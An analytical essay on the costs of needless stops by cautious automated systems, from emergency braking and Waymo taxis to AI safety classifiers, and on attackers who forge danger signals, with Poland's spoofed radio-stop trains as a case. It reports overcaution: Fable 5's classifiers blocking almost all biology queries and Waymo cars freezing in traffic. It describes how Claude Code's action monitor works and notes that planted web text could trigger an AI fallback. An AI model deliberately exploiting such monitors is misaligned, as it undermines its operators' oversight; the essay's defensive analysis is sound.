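# The cost of a false stop and an adversary's leverage over cautious AI systems

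## Why a cautious system stops, and what a needless stop costs

Many automated systems have a fallback, which is what they do instead of their task when they judge that danger may be present. A car brakes, a chatbot refuses to answer, or a software agent hands the decision to a person. Sensors and classifiers make mistakes, so some fallbacks happen when there is no danger. Designers usually accept the harm from these false fallbacks, or needless stops, because missing a real danger would be worse. This reasoning assumes that the mistakes are accidental, but anyone who can fake the signs of danger can cause needless stops at will. The leverage ratio measures such an attacker's power over the system. It is the damage per stop divided by the attacker's cost of causing it.

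### A brake and a programming agent

Automatic emergency braking is an everyday example of a cautious system that stops. Sensors detect that a vehicle is about to hit a car or a pedestrian, and the system brakes if the driver has not. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finalized a rule requiring the technology on passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The agency expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Finalizes Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*.

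Automatic emergency braking sometimes activates when nothing is in the way. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns about 250,000 heavy trucks made by Daimler. The regulator had collected 347 reports that may involve braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about five miles per hour.

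The AI agent is Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic that runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second AI model, a classifier, checks risky actions before they run. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. The rest go through a quick filter instructed to err toward blocking, and anything it flags gets a slower second check. A blocked agent first looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops and a human takes over; if no human is there, the run ends. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used this setting by default since August 2026.

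### Two ways to be wrong

Both systems can make two kinds of mistake. They can stop when there was no danger, and everything the operator and anyone else lose through one such stop is the stop cost, S. Or they can carry on when the danger was real, and the resulting loss is the harm cost, H.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Claude Code's quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. Adding the second look brought that down to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (With 52 cases, neither of those last two figures is very precise.)

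S varies enormously, even between machines that make the same mistake. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation into 695,000 Teslas that slowed down for no visible reason under cruise control, typically by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. There were about 25,900 reports, and the regulator identified no collisions. Drivers pressed the accelerator and drove on. The Daimler file has far fewer reports but 24 crashes. Neither file includes unreported events, so we can't calculate the average harm per false activation from them, but they show that it can range from a fright to a death. The programming agent usually only has to retry once. Anthropic points out that even a 0.4% error rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false block ended the session.

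Strangers often bear part of S. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a backlog of requests caused delays that added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. The problem arose without any attack, because many cars paused at once, so S for one car depends on how many others have stopped.

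The same company's cars have also failed to stop when they should have. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo vehicles that drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents came after a software update meant to fix the problem. A general instruction to be more careful would not have helped with both errors, because a fleet can be too cautious at one kind of intersection and not cautious enough near school buses.

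### Where the threshold comes from

How sure of danger should a system be before it stops? Let p be its estimate of the probability that the danger is real. If it carries on, the expected loss is p × H. If it stops, the stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × S. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

pH > (1 − p)S

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives

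p(S + H) > S

and therefore

p > S / (S + H)

The right-hand side is the caution threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. If a missed danger is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, it is about 1%. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general version for any choice between two classes and stressed that it can therefore be right to act as if something is true even when it is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

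The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Medical decision theory has the same rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic form, due to Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. (Their B corresponds to H in this section, and their H to S.) Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not widely adopted the formula, because its thresholds seem implausibly far from those seen in practice. Doctors do still weigh the same two errors by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because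 it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy.

The derivation mistakenly counts no loss from a stop when the danger was real, even though a cancelled trip loses its fare either way. Elkan found the same mistake in the costs supplied with a loan dataset, which penalized the bank for turning away a good customer but not a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The fix is to define H as the loss beyond the loss from stopping. When H is a hundred times S, the correction moves the threshold only from 0.99% to 1%, so it can be ignored.

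A more practical problem is that p has to be a probability, and an alarm is only a signal. Turning the alarm into a probability takes three more numbers.

### Ten thousand trips

Suppose a company runs driverless vehicles that make 10,000 trips a month, and about one of those trips involves a real danger. The base rate of danger is then about one in 10,000. A monitor on board detects 90% of real dangers, but it also sounds on 0.1% of safe trips, which is its false-alarm rate. A needless stop costs $1,000 and a missed danger costs $100,000. These are invented, round figures.

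The threshold is 1,000/101,000, or just under 1%. In an average month the monitor raises 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones (0.1% of 9,999 safe trips). A given alarm therefore has about an 8% chance of being real (0.9/10.9).

Most people would guess a much higher chance of danger after an alarm from a monitor that is right on 99.9% of safe trips. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this error with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The fleet has the same base rate, so an alarm from a monitor as accurate as that test would mean a 0.98% chance of danger. That is just below the 0.99% threshold, so the company would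 do very slightly better to ignore the alarm. The fleet's actual monitor misses more dangers than Axelsson's test would, but it raises a tenth as many false alarms, which is enough to make its alarms worth stopping for.

Reducing false alarms usually makes an alarm more trustworthy than catching more dangers does. If the fleet's monitor caught every danger instead of 90% of them, the chance that an alarm is real would rise from 8% to 9%. If it still caught 90% but gave a tenth as many false alarms, the chance would be 47%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for software that detects intruders in a computer network. With a million log records a day and two intrusions among them, even a detector that never missed would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

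Still, 8% is well above 1%. Carrying on after an alarm has an expected cost of about $8,300, against about $920 for stopping. So the vehicle should stop, even though eleven alarms out of twelve are false. When the monitor is silent, the chance of danger is about one in 100,000 and the vehicle should drive on. Over a month the possible policies compare like this:

| Policy | Needless stops | Missed dangers | Monthly cost |
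|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 1 | about $100,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | about 10 | 0.1 | about $20,000 |
| Stop on every trip | 9,999 | 0 | about $10 million |

Needless stops account for half of the $20,000, and the one danger in ten that the monitor misses accounts for the other half. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* examines the same choice in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive because real hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes a waiting-time policy for responding to signals, as a compromise. The fleet doesn't need such a policy, because obeying the monitor costs $80,000 a month less than ignoring it.

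An operator who obeys the alarms therefore accepts ten or eleven needless stops for each danger caught, and is right to. Even with a worse monitor, obeying the alarms would be better than ignoring them, up to a break-even false-alarm rate of 0.9%, or ninety needless stops a month.

When H is a catastrophe, a very large number of needless stops is tolerable. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that send certain requests to a less capable model, which the company calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that at launch the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, expecting many false positives, because help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. Even the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model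 we’ve ever seen*. If H is a million times S, the rule recommends stopping at a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so the policy was not obviously unreasonable. It is harder to judge whether the policy was right, since Anthropic's account doesn't estimate H or S. In August 2026, a retrained classifier that better distinguished benign questions from dangerous ones cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

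### Someone who wants the stop

The false alarms discussed so far have been accidents. Security research mostly considers attackers who want to avoid setting off the alarm. Lakshminarayana, Yau and Teo (2017), in *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation*, studied an attacker who feeds false sensor readings to a power grid's voltage controller. They defined the cost of missed attacks by comparing the controller with a perfect detector under the most damaging attack they could compute, and the cost of false alarms by making the same comparison with no attack. The defender then sets the alarm threshold to balance the two costs. This approach makes sense against their attacker, who loses whenever the alarm sounds and so keeps the false readings small enough to usually escape detection.

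Other people would welcome the alarm. A saboteur wants the fleet to lose money, and every forged alarm (a sign of danger produced on purpose when there is none) costs it $1,000. A rival company wants the stranded passengers and can profit even if it gains only a small part of what the fleet loses. An extortionist causes a few stops to show that the threat is real, then offers to cause no more in exchange for a fee. Someone escaping inspection may not care about S if the machine that stops is a patrol robot or a cargo scanner, because they want an hour with nobody watching. A protester wants people to see the vehicles standing still.

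They need the vehicle to work as its designers intended, on evidence they have supplied, so none of them has to break into it or disable its brakes. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes such situations, in which each side's result depends on the other side's choices as well as its own. A shadow on the road doesn't change with the fleet's threshold, but a person can find out roughly where the threshold lies and supply evidence that falls just above it.

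The evidence that makes a system stop can also be text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* states that Fable 5's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can set off a block. In principle, the author of a web page can therefore cause a fallback in a stranger's conversation, and doing so may take no longer than writing a paragraph.

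## Measuring leverage: damage caused per dollar the attacker spends

The leverage ratio is S/k, where S is the stop cost and k is the trigger cost, the amount the attacker pays to cause one more needless stop.

In the fleet that makes 10,000 trips a month, a needless stop costs $1,000. Suppose a saboteur can forge an alarm for $5, perhaps with a cardboard figure at the curb. Every dollar the saboteur spends then does $200 of damage. Accidental false alarms already cost the company about $10,000 a month, and the saboteur could double that by spending $50 on ten forged alarms.

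### The griefing factor

The ratio has a precedent in the design of blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers. Nobody controls who takes part, so a blockchain has to survive participants who want to do harm. In *Discouragement Attacks*, Buterin (2018) gives a system a griefing factor of N if an attacker can make the other participants lose $N by giving up $1. The name comes from video games, where griefing means spoiling the game for others without gaining by it. *The Triangle of Harm* (Buterin, 2019) argues that systems should be designed so that the harm to victims never exceeds a fixed multiple of the attacker's cost.

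George (2023) worked out the mathematics in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, starting from a small game. Alice and Bob each choose A or B without knowing the other's choice. They earn money only if both choose A.

| | Bob plays A | Bob plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays A | Alice $1, Bob $2 | nothing for either |
| Alice plays B | nothing for either | nothing for either |

Neither player can ever earn more by choosing B, so Alice can expect Bob to choose A. If she chooses B anyway, she gives up $1 and Bob loses $2. The griefing factor divides the victim's loss by the attacker's:

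(Bob's payoff without the attack − Bob's payoff with it) / (Alice's payoff without the attack − Alice's payoff with it) = (2 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 2

Bob can wreck the game too, but he would give up $2 to take $1 from Alice, so his griefing factor is 1/2. Nobody earns anything in either case, but Alice does four times as much damage per dollar as Bob. A griefing factor must therefore be defined for a particular attacker.

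With more than two players, George distinguishes the harm to one victim from the total harm to everyone except the attacker. *PREStO* (2019), a framework for comparing blockchain designs, likewise separates a griefing factor against one participant from one against the whole network. The leverage ratio measures total harm, because S includes what strangers lose. Its denominator differs slightly from that of George's factor, which counts the reward Alice forgoes in the game. A saboteur was never going to earn anything from the fleet, so the leverage ratio counts the cash and time the saboteur spends and the risk they take.

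### Why the motive can wait

The calculation doesn't depend on why Alice wants to hurt Bob. She might be angry with him, or she might have bet a third person that he would end the day with nothing. Economists who study sabotage have typically included the saboteur's incentives in the game's payoffs, as George notes, and that requires knowing those incentives.

A designer often can't know an attacker's motives. *PREStO* mentions the "Goldfinger attack", in which someone attacks one cryptocurrency to raise the value of others, so the profit comes entirely from outside the system under attack. George adds that some blockchain users will accept small losses just to annoy people. But the designer can still estimate how much a stop costs and how much an attacker must spend to cause one, and dividing the first by the second gives the leverage.

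The motive comes back in when the question is whether a particular person will attack. Suppose that person values each dollar of the victim's loss at b dollars. One more stop is worth bS to them and costs them k, so they attack when

bS > k

or, dividing both sides by bk,

S/k > 1/b

A rival taxi company that gains two cents for every dollar the fleet loses has a b of 0.02, so it attacks if the ratio is above 50. The fleet's ratio is 200, and each $5 alarm earns the rival $20. A ratio of 200 deters only people with a b below 0.005, who wouldn't pay half a cent to see the company lose a dollar. If the company lowered the ratio to 10, the rival would lose money on every alarm, and only someone with a b above 0.1 would attack.

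*An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* expresses the same condition with a number λ for each player, who is willing to grief whenever the griefing factor is at least λ, so λ is 1/b. George therefore advises designers to make the available griefing factors as small as possible, so that an attacker would need a correspondingly large outside reward. This advice has a limit, because b can be greater than 1. A government at war may be willing to spend $2 to cost its enemy $1, so keeping the griefing factor below 1 does not guarantee protection.

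### What a stop costs

S is easier to estimate in parts. A simple version is

S = machines stopped × (hours stopped × loss per hour + cost of restarting)

The loss per hour covers both the service the operator fails to provide and the harm to bystanders. In an invented example, the fleet's $1,000 loss could come from a vehicle that stands still for two hours. Each hour, the company loses $300 in fares and refunds, and the drivers stuck behind the vehicle lose time worth $150. A technician to restart it costs another $100.

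Small changes in circumstances can change S a lot. If the technician takes four hours to arrive instead of two, S rises to $1,900 and the ratio to 380. If one cardboard figure stops ten vehicles, S is $10,000 and the ratio is 2,000, since the attacker still pays only $5. That figure assumes ten stranded cars do ten times the harm of one, but Waymo's trouble during the San Francisco power cut suggests they do more.

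Sometimes the attacker can choose how long the stop lasts. George describes an attack on Arbitrum, a network that runs computations for the Ethereum blockchain. If two participants report different results, the software leads them step by step to the point where they disagree. An attacker can deliberately submit a false result and then take the maximum permitted time for every reply.

The number of systems that one trigger reaches can matter just as much. George's example is the Lightning Network, which passes Bitcoin payments through a series of intermediaries. If the final recipient is an attacker who doesn't respond, every intermediary's money stays locked until a timer runs out. Staying silent takes the same effort with ten intermediaries as with two, so the griefing factor grows with the length of the route.

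### What a trigger costs

The attacker's main costs are equipment, access, skill and the risk of punishment. *A Qualitative Empirical Analysis of Human Post-Exploitation Behavior* (2021), which models hackers and the defenders who try to deceive them, points out that equipment, expertise and attitude to risk all differ between attackers. Access also differs, since an employee with a key can walk into a depot that an outsider would have to break into. So k has no single value for a system, and an operator who wants a cautious estimate should base it on the plausible attacker with the lowest costs.

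k includes the risk of punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by what the attacker would pay to avoid the consequences. If the saboteur has one chance in 1,000 of being caught per alarm and would pay $20,000 to avoid the consequences, the risk adds $20 to the $5, and the ratio falls from 200 to 40. *Attack-Defense Quantification Based On Game-Theory* (2019) treats the risk of exposure as the attacker's entire cost, on the grounds that it influences attackers' decisions more than computing or network resources do. This simplifies the model but would fail for an attacker whom the police can't reach.

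The attacker's cost per stop, k, also includes failed attempts. If only one forged alarm in four fools the monitor, the saboteur pays for an average of four cardboard figures per stop, so k is $20 before counting any risk of arrest.

Set-up costs need separate treatment, because the attacker pays them only once. Suppose the saboteur must first spend $2,000 finding out what fools the monitor, and after that each alarm costs $5 and always works. Leave out the risk of arrest. The damage per dollar then depends heavily on how many stops the saboteur causes:

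| Stops caused | Total spending | Total damage | Damage per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,005 | $1,000 | 0.5 |
| 10 | $2,050 | $10,000 | 4.9 |
| 100 | $2,500 | $100,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 | $7,000 | $1,000,000 | 143 |

The rival company with a b of 0.02 earns $20 from each stop and spends $5 on it, so it needs 134 stops to recover the $2,000. If it expects the fleet's operator to fix the weakness after ten stops, it won't start. Once it has spent the $2,000, it only has to decide whether the next stop is worth $5, and the ratio for that decision is the full 200. If somebody posts the method online, everyone who reads it can skip the $2,000.

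### The Polish trains

In August 2023 people stopped dozens of trains in Poland by imitating radio-stop, a safety signal for every train within a small radius to brake. Any train or railway post can send the signal, according to Poland's computer emergency response team in The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). Letting any of them send it makes sense in an emergency, because a worker who sees two trains heading for each other has no time to ask for permission. PKP PLK, which runs the tracks, credits the system with preventing many dangerous incidents.

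The receivers could not check who had sent the signal, which consists of three tones on a known frequency. Schneier on Security's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that $30 of off-the-shelf radio equipment was enough to send it and that people had described the method on train forums and YouTube for years.

At about 23:30 on August 25, someone sent the signal near Szczecin, in the northwest. More than 20 trains stopped, and traffic resumed at around 02:00, according to the transport portal CFTS. That Sunday, false signals on a line in the northeast stopped four passenger trains and three freight trains. Two days later, false signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

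According to published accounts, the Szczecin incident stopped about 20 trains, and traffic resumed after two and a half hours. If every train waited that long, the loss was 50 train-hours, but it may have been far less. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio-stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, the operator says needless radio-stops are fairly common and delay passenger trains by anything from tens of seconds to a dozen or so minutes. Its president, Ireneusz Merchel, says in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and driver immediately check whether the signal came from their area, and if it didn't, the train moves on within minutes. At ten minutes per train, the loss near Szczecin would be just over three train-hours. But the operator had an obvious interest in playing down the disruption, and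 two and a half hours without normal traffic suggests longer delays.

Neither the operator nor these news reports put a price on the passengers' lost time, the late freight, the crews' extra hours or the police investigation. It is also unclear whether S should include a risk of accidents. The operator insisted that false signals never affect safety, while prosecutors accused the suspects in the northeast of having "created a direct danger of a traffic disaster". The calculation below leaves out accidents and uses $500 per train-hour for everything else, a round number not based on data. The resulting loss is between about $1,700 and $25,000.

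The equipment cost $30, and the attacker could learn the skill on YouTube and only had to be within radio range. The radio can be reused, so the next incident requires almost no further spending on equipment.

The attacker's cost, k, also includes the risk of punishment. Police detained two men, aged 24 and 29, hours after Sunday's incidents in the northeast. Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that a court approved three months' detention, that the charges carried between six months and eight years in prison, and that one of the suspects was a police officer, who lost his job. If we assume that whoever stopped the trains near Szczecin faced a 5% chance of being caught and would have paid $100,000 to avoid the consequences, this risk adds $5,000 to k.

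Treating the whole incident as one trigger (nobody has published how many times the sender transmitted) gives the following range:

| | Trains delayed 10 minutes each | Trains delayed 2.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Train-hours lost | 3.3 | 50 |
| Loss at an assumed $500 per train-hour | $1,700 | $25,000 |
| Damage per dollar, counting only the $30 radio | 56 | 830 |
| Damage per dollar, adding $5,000 for expected punishment | 0.3 | 5 |

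On these assumptions, the radio makes up less than 1% of the attacker's cost, although it gets most of the attention in accounts of the incident. The threat of prison adds far more. An attacker who feels sure of not being traced faces the ratios in the second-to-last row, because the bottom row applies only to people who take that threat seriously. Some attackers probably don't make this calculation at all. The Record cites a radio report that one of the two suspects was allegedly drunk when police arrested him.

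At that point, the authorities had not yet said whether the sabotage was a prank, a Russian operation or something else, according to ASIS International's *Polish Pranksters or Russian Saboteurs*. The attackers had also broadcast the Russian anthem and parts of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and a Polish security official described the sabotage as being in support of Russia. The damage and the price of the radio are the same whatever the motive, so the ratio for the equipment alone can be estimated without waiting for the investigation. But b would depend on the motive. Poland's railways carry weapons to Ukraine, so a Russian agent might value an hour's delay at far more than it costs the railway, while a prankster might lose interest after one evening.

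### Where the ratio falls short

Total damage depends on the attacker's budget and opportunities as well as the ratio. At a ratio of 200, a saboteur with $50 could buy ten stops, while one with $50,000 could buy a stop on every trip the fleet makes in a month and cost the company $10 million. If the richer saboteur can only reach a street where 30 of the vehicles pass each month, that month's damage can't exceed $30,000.

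All this can be put back in. An attacker for whom bS is greater than k can cause a total loss of

S × (budget / k or the number of opportunities, whichever is smaller)

The result is the exploitable paralysis, the total loss from needless stops that an attacker can profitably cause in a given period. A designer usually knows much less about potential attackers' budgets than about the system, so it makes sense to estimate the ratio separately. George makes a similar point about blockchains, where small griefing factors provide security as long as one can assume an upper limit on the attacker's outside rewards.

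The ratio can also be misleading when k, the attacker's cost, is close to zero. Buterin and George both define the griefing factor as infinite if the attacker loses nothing, so a free trick that makes a car brake for one second gets the same score as a free trick that closes a port. When k is tiny but not zero, changing the estimate from one cent to a tenth of a cent multiplies the ratio by ten, although the difference would deter almost no one.

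In practice k is often larger than it looks, as the Polish case shows, because it should include the attacker's time and the risk of arrest. Where k really is negligible, S multiplied by the number of opportunities is a better measure than the ratio, because money no longer limits the attacker.

This measure is harder to apply to attackers who make a direct profit. George excludes them from the definition of griefing because a griefer must accept a loss, but a profitable attack is surely more worrying than one that loses money. *Griefing-Penalty* (2020) studies an attacker on the Lightning Network who ties up a competitor's capacity so that payments have to go through the attacker. The attacker keeps the extra fees, and the network's standard payment contract imposes no penalty.

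An attack can also start out as a loss and become profitable later. In Buterin's example, an attacker controls half of a blockchain's validators, who deposit money and earn rewards for helping to keep it running. The attacker can cost the other half $3 by giving up $1. Some of the victims then leave because the work is no longer worthwhile, and in many designs this raises the rewards for those who remain. If the increase gives each half back $1.50, the attacker ends up 50 cents ahead. The griefing factor of 3 doesn't include this gain because it measures only the losses before the victims respond. A taxi company that strands its rival's passengers could profit in the same way if those passengers switch to it permanently.

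The attack condition can accommodate these people with one more term. Let g be whatever the attacker gains from a stop regardless of how much the victim loses. The attacker goes ahead when

bS + g > k

Someone who stops a patrol robot to avoid being seen may have a b of zero and a large g. Reducing the stop's cost to the robot's owner would not discourage that person, though making the stop harder to trigger might. For such an attacker, S/k still measures the damage per dollar but does not help predict the attack.

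Finally, money is a poor measure of some losses. *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* notes that an attack may cause delay rather than a purely financial loss. An average price for an hour's delay treats a passenger who misses dinner the same as one who misses an operation. If a needless stop can kill someone, the value placed on a life may far outweigh everything else in S.

One option is to measure the damage in its own units. If the trains near Szczecin all waited two and a half hours, the attacker caused about 1.7 train-hours of delay per dollar of equipment, a figure that needs no assumption about what an hour is worth. It would be enough to compare two ways of attacking the same railway, or the same attack before and after a change in procedure, but not to compare a stopped train with a chatbot's refusal to answer. That comparison needs a common scale such as money, and a range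 like the one in the Polish table is then safer than a single number.

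## Whether a threshold set without attackers is still right when they appear

The fleet's operator chose to stop at every alarm after looking at benign data, from months when nobody was trying to stop its vehicles. In those months an alarm had an 8% chance of being real, well above the caution threshold of about 1%. A saboteur who only forges alarms doesn't change that threshold, S/(S + H), because it depends only on the two costs. But forged alarms make any given alarm less likely to be real, so the old policy can be wrong even if the company got both costs right.

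### What an attacker changes

The comparison is easier to follow in odds, meaning the number of real alarms for each false one. Stopping when p > S/(S + H) is the same as stopping when

(real dangers × detection rate) / (safe trips × false-alarm rate) > S/H

For the fleet, the left-hand side is 0.9/10, or about 1 to 11, and the right-hand side is 1 to 100.

Shadows and sensor faults don't react to the company's policy, so last year's false-alarm rate is a reasonable guide to next month's. Once someone starts forging alarms, they choose the rate, so the company can no longer plan on ten needless stops a month.

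Forged alarms also make every alarm weaker evidence of danger, because the monitor can't distinguish them from the rest. Even when a vehicle detects an actual child in the road, its signal now warrants less confidence than the same signal did before attackers appeared.

Both changes are reasons to stop less readily. But people willing to forge alarms may also be willing to cause real harm, for instance by replacing the cardboard figure with a concrete block. If real dangers become more common, the company has a reason to stop more readily. So we can't tell from the arrival of attackers alone whether the old policy is now too cautious or not cautious enough.

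### Forged alarms on 2% of trips

Suppose the saboteur forges an alarm on 2% of trips, or 200 a month. With the ten accidental ones, that makes 210 false alarms a month against an average of 0.9 real dangers caught, so the chance that a given alarm is real falls to 0.4%. Obeying the alarms now costs $210,000 a month in needless stops, plus an average of $10,000 for the dangers the monitor misses. Ignoring them still costs $100,000.

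| Forged alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is real | Cost of obeying | Cost of ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 40 | 1.8% | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 80 | 0.99% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 200 | 0.43% | $220,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | $1,020,000 | $100,000 |

At 200 forged alarms, the company would do better to drive on whenever its own monitor sounds.

That conclusion assumes the saboteur is only bluffing. Each real danger per month adds $90,000 to the value of obeying the alarms, so with 210 false alarms the two policies break even at 2.3 real dangers a month. Little more than one extra danger a month would make stopping the better policy again.

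The company would also find it hard to detect a rise in real dangers from an average of one a month to 2.3. Even at the old rate, about one month in four would have two or more by chance, so the rise could take many months to confirm. Two hundred extra alarms would be obvious within days. The company would therefore see evidence for stopping less long before it saw evidence for stopping more, and if it reacted to whatever it saw first, it could switch off its protection just as real dangers were increasing.

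### The most that forged alarms can cost

There is a limit to the damage if the company knows how many alarms are forgeries and is free to ignore them. Let D be the number of real dangers the monitor catches in a month, A the number of accidental false alarms and F the number of forged ones. Obeying the alarms saves D × H and costs (A + F) × S, so it is worthwhile as long as

(A + F) × S < D × H

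Before the attack, F was zero and the alarm was worth D × H − A × S, which is $90,000 − $10,000 = $80,000 a month. Every forged alarm the company obeys takes $1,000 from that. After 80 of them nothing is left, and the company can ignore the alarms from then on. Its loss from forgery is therefore

F × S or D × H − A × S, whichever is smaller

The saboteur can do no more damage than the alarm is worth. At $5 each, 80 cardboard figures cost $400 and do $80,000 of damage, which is the alarm's full value, so an 81st would add nothing.

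Past the ceiling, the company's loss comes from accidents instead of delays, and a saboteur who wanted to strand passengers can no longer do so. The company's accountants may treat a $100,000 loss the same whether it comes from stops or from a crash, but the people in the vehicles will care about the difference because a crash can hurt them.

This ceiling depends on three assumptions. First, the company must be allowed to ignore alarms, and a regulator might well forbid it. (Operators who switch off a warning after too many false alarms are making the same choice, usually without calculating the costs.) Second, each stop must cost the same no matter how many there are. Third, real dangers must stay as rare as they were after the company stops reacting to alarms. That is doubtful if the saboteur is watching, because they could forge alarms until the vehicles ignore them and then put a real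 obstacle in the road. Each such obstacle would cost $100,000, and the ceiling would no longer apply.

The company must also know the forgery rate. If it keeps obeying alarms without suspecting forgery, its losses grow until the saboteur runs out of trips, at about $10 million a month. Ignoring alarms when nobody is forging them costs it $80,000 a month.

The company can avoid both mistakes by estimating the probability of an attack. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody will forge 200 alarms next month. Obeying the alarms then costs $40,000 on average, which is the usual $20,000 plus a tenth of the $200,000 that the forged alarms would cost. That is much cheaper than ignoring the alarms, and obeying stays cheaper until the chance of an attack reaches 40%.

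The company can also count alarms as the month goes on. For example, it could obey them until there have been 90 needless stops, then ignore them for the rest of the month. In the worst case, a saboteur causes all 90 on the first day. The company then pays $90,000 for the stops and another $100,000 for going almost the whole month unprotected. The total of $190,000 is nearly double the cost of ignoring alarms from the start, but far less than $10 million. The rule works only if the company finds out soon after each stop whether the alarm was false.

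### Games against an attacker who hides

Game theorists have studied how to set a threshold when an attacker will react to it. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models a defender running a water network whose pressure sensors an attacker can corrupt. The defender first commits to a detection threshold. The attacker, who can work out what it is, then chooses which hour to attack. A game with this order of play is called a Stackelberg game, and it suits security because a detector usually stays in place for a long time while attackers study it.

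A more sensitive detector catches an attack sooner but raises more false alarms, and the defender pays to investigate each one. In the simulated network, detecting an attack without delay meant a false-alarm rate of 95%, while accepting a 23-hour delay reduced it to 2%. An attack did more damage per hour when demand for water was higher.

When each false alarm lost the defender 8 units, the best fixed threshold allowed a detection delay of six hours. The attacker's best reply was to start at hour 9, and the defender lost 181.86 units over the day, 99 from the attack and about 83 from false alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues then let the defender change the threshold during the day, at 10 units per change, and the loss fell to 138.88. The best schedule kept the detector very insensitive until hour 11, made it very sensitive from hour 12 to hour 15, when demand was high, and relaxed it slightly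 afterwards. At 45 units or more per change, a single threshold all day was better.

A defender who expects an intelligent attacker should be most alert when an attack would do the most harm. But the attacker in this model wants to avoid alarms and cannot raise the false-alarm rate, which depends only on the threshold. An attacker who wanted false alarms would read the same threshold schedule and strike between hours 12 and 15, when the detector is easiest to set off.

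The same assumption runs through much of this literature. Galinkin, Pountourakis and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation of Attacker Defender Interaction in a Noisy Security Game*, modelled an attacker who takes over one computer after another while the defender counts alerts. When the count reaches a threshold chosen in advance, the defender shuts the system down and the attacker gets nothing. If p is the chance that an attacker's move causes an alert and q the chance of an alert from noise, the threshold they derive is

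(1/p, rounded up) × (p + q − pq), rounded down

This is the expected number of alerts, from both causes, by the time the attacker's moves have caused one. If p is 10% and q is 30%, the defender shuts down at the third alert.

The simulation covered 400 combinations of p and q, with a million trials of each. An attacker who could see the alert count captured 9.47 computers on average. One who knew p and q but couldn't see the count captured 3.82, and one who knew neither captured 2.38. According to the paper, defenders' best strategy becomes very aggressive if they assume attackers know everything, whereas a more accurate assumption may keep systems running for longer.

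The formula seems to trigger shutdowns too readily even without forged alarms. The model assigns a very large penalty to shutting down when no attacker is present, but that penalty doesn't appear in the formula. In the example above, noise alone produces three alerts in ten steps on average. Three alerts would also be an easy way for an attacker to force a shutdown.

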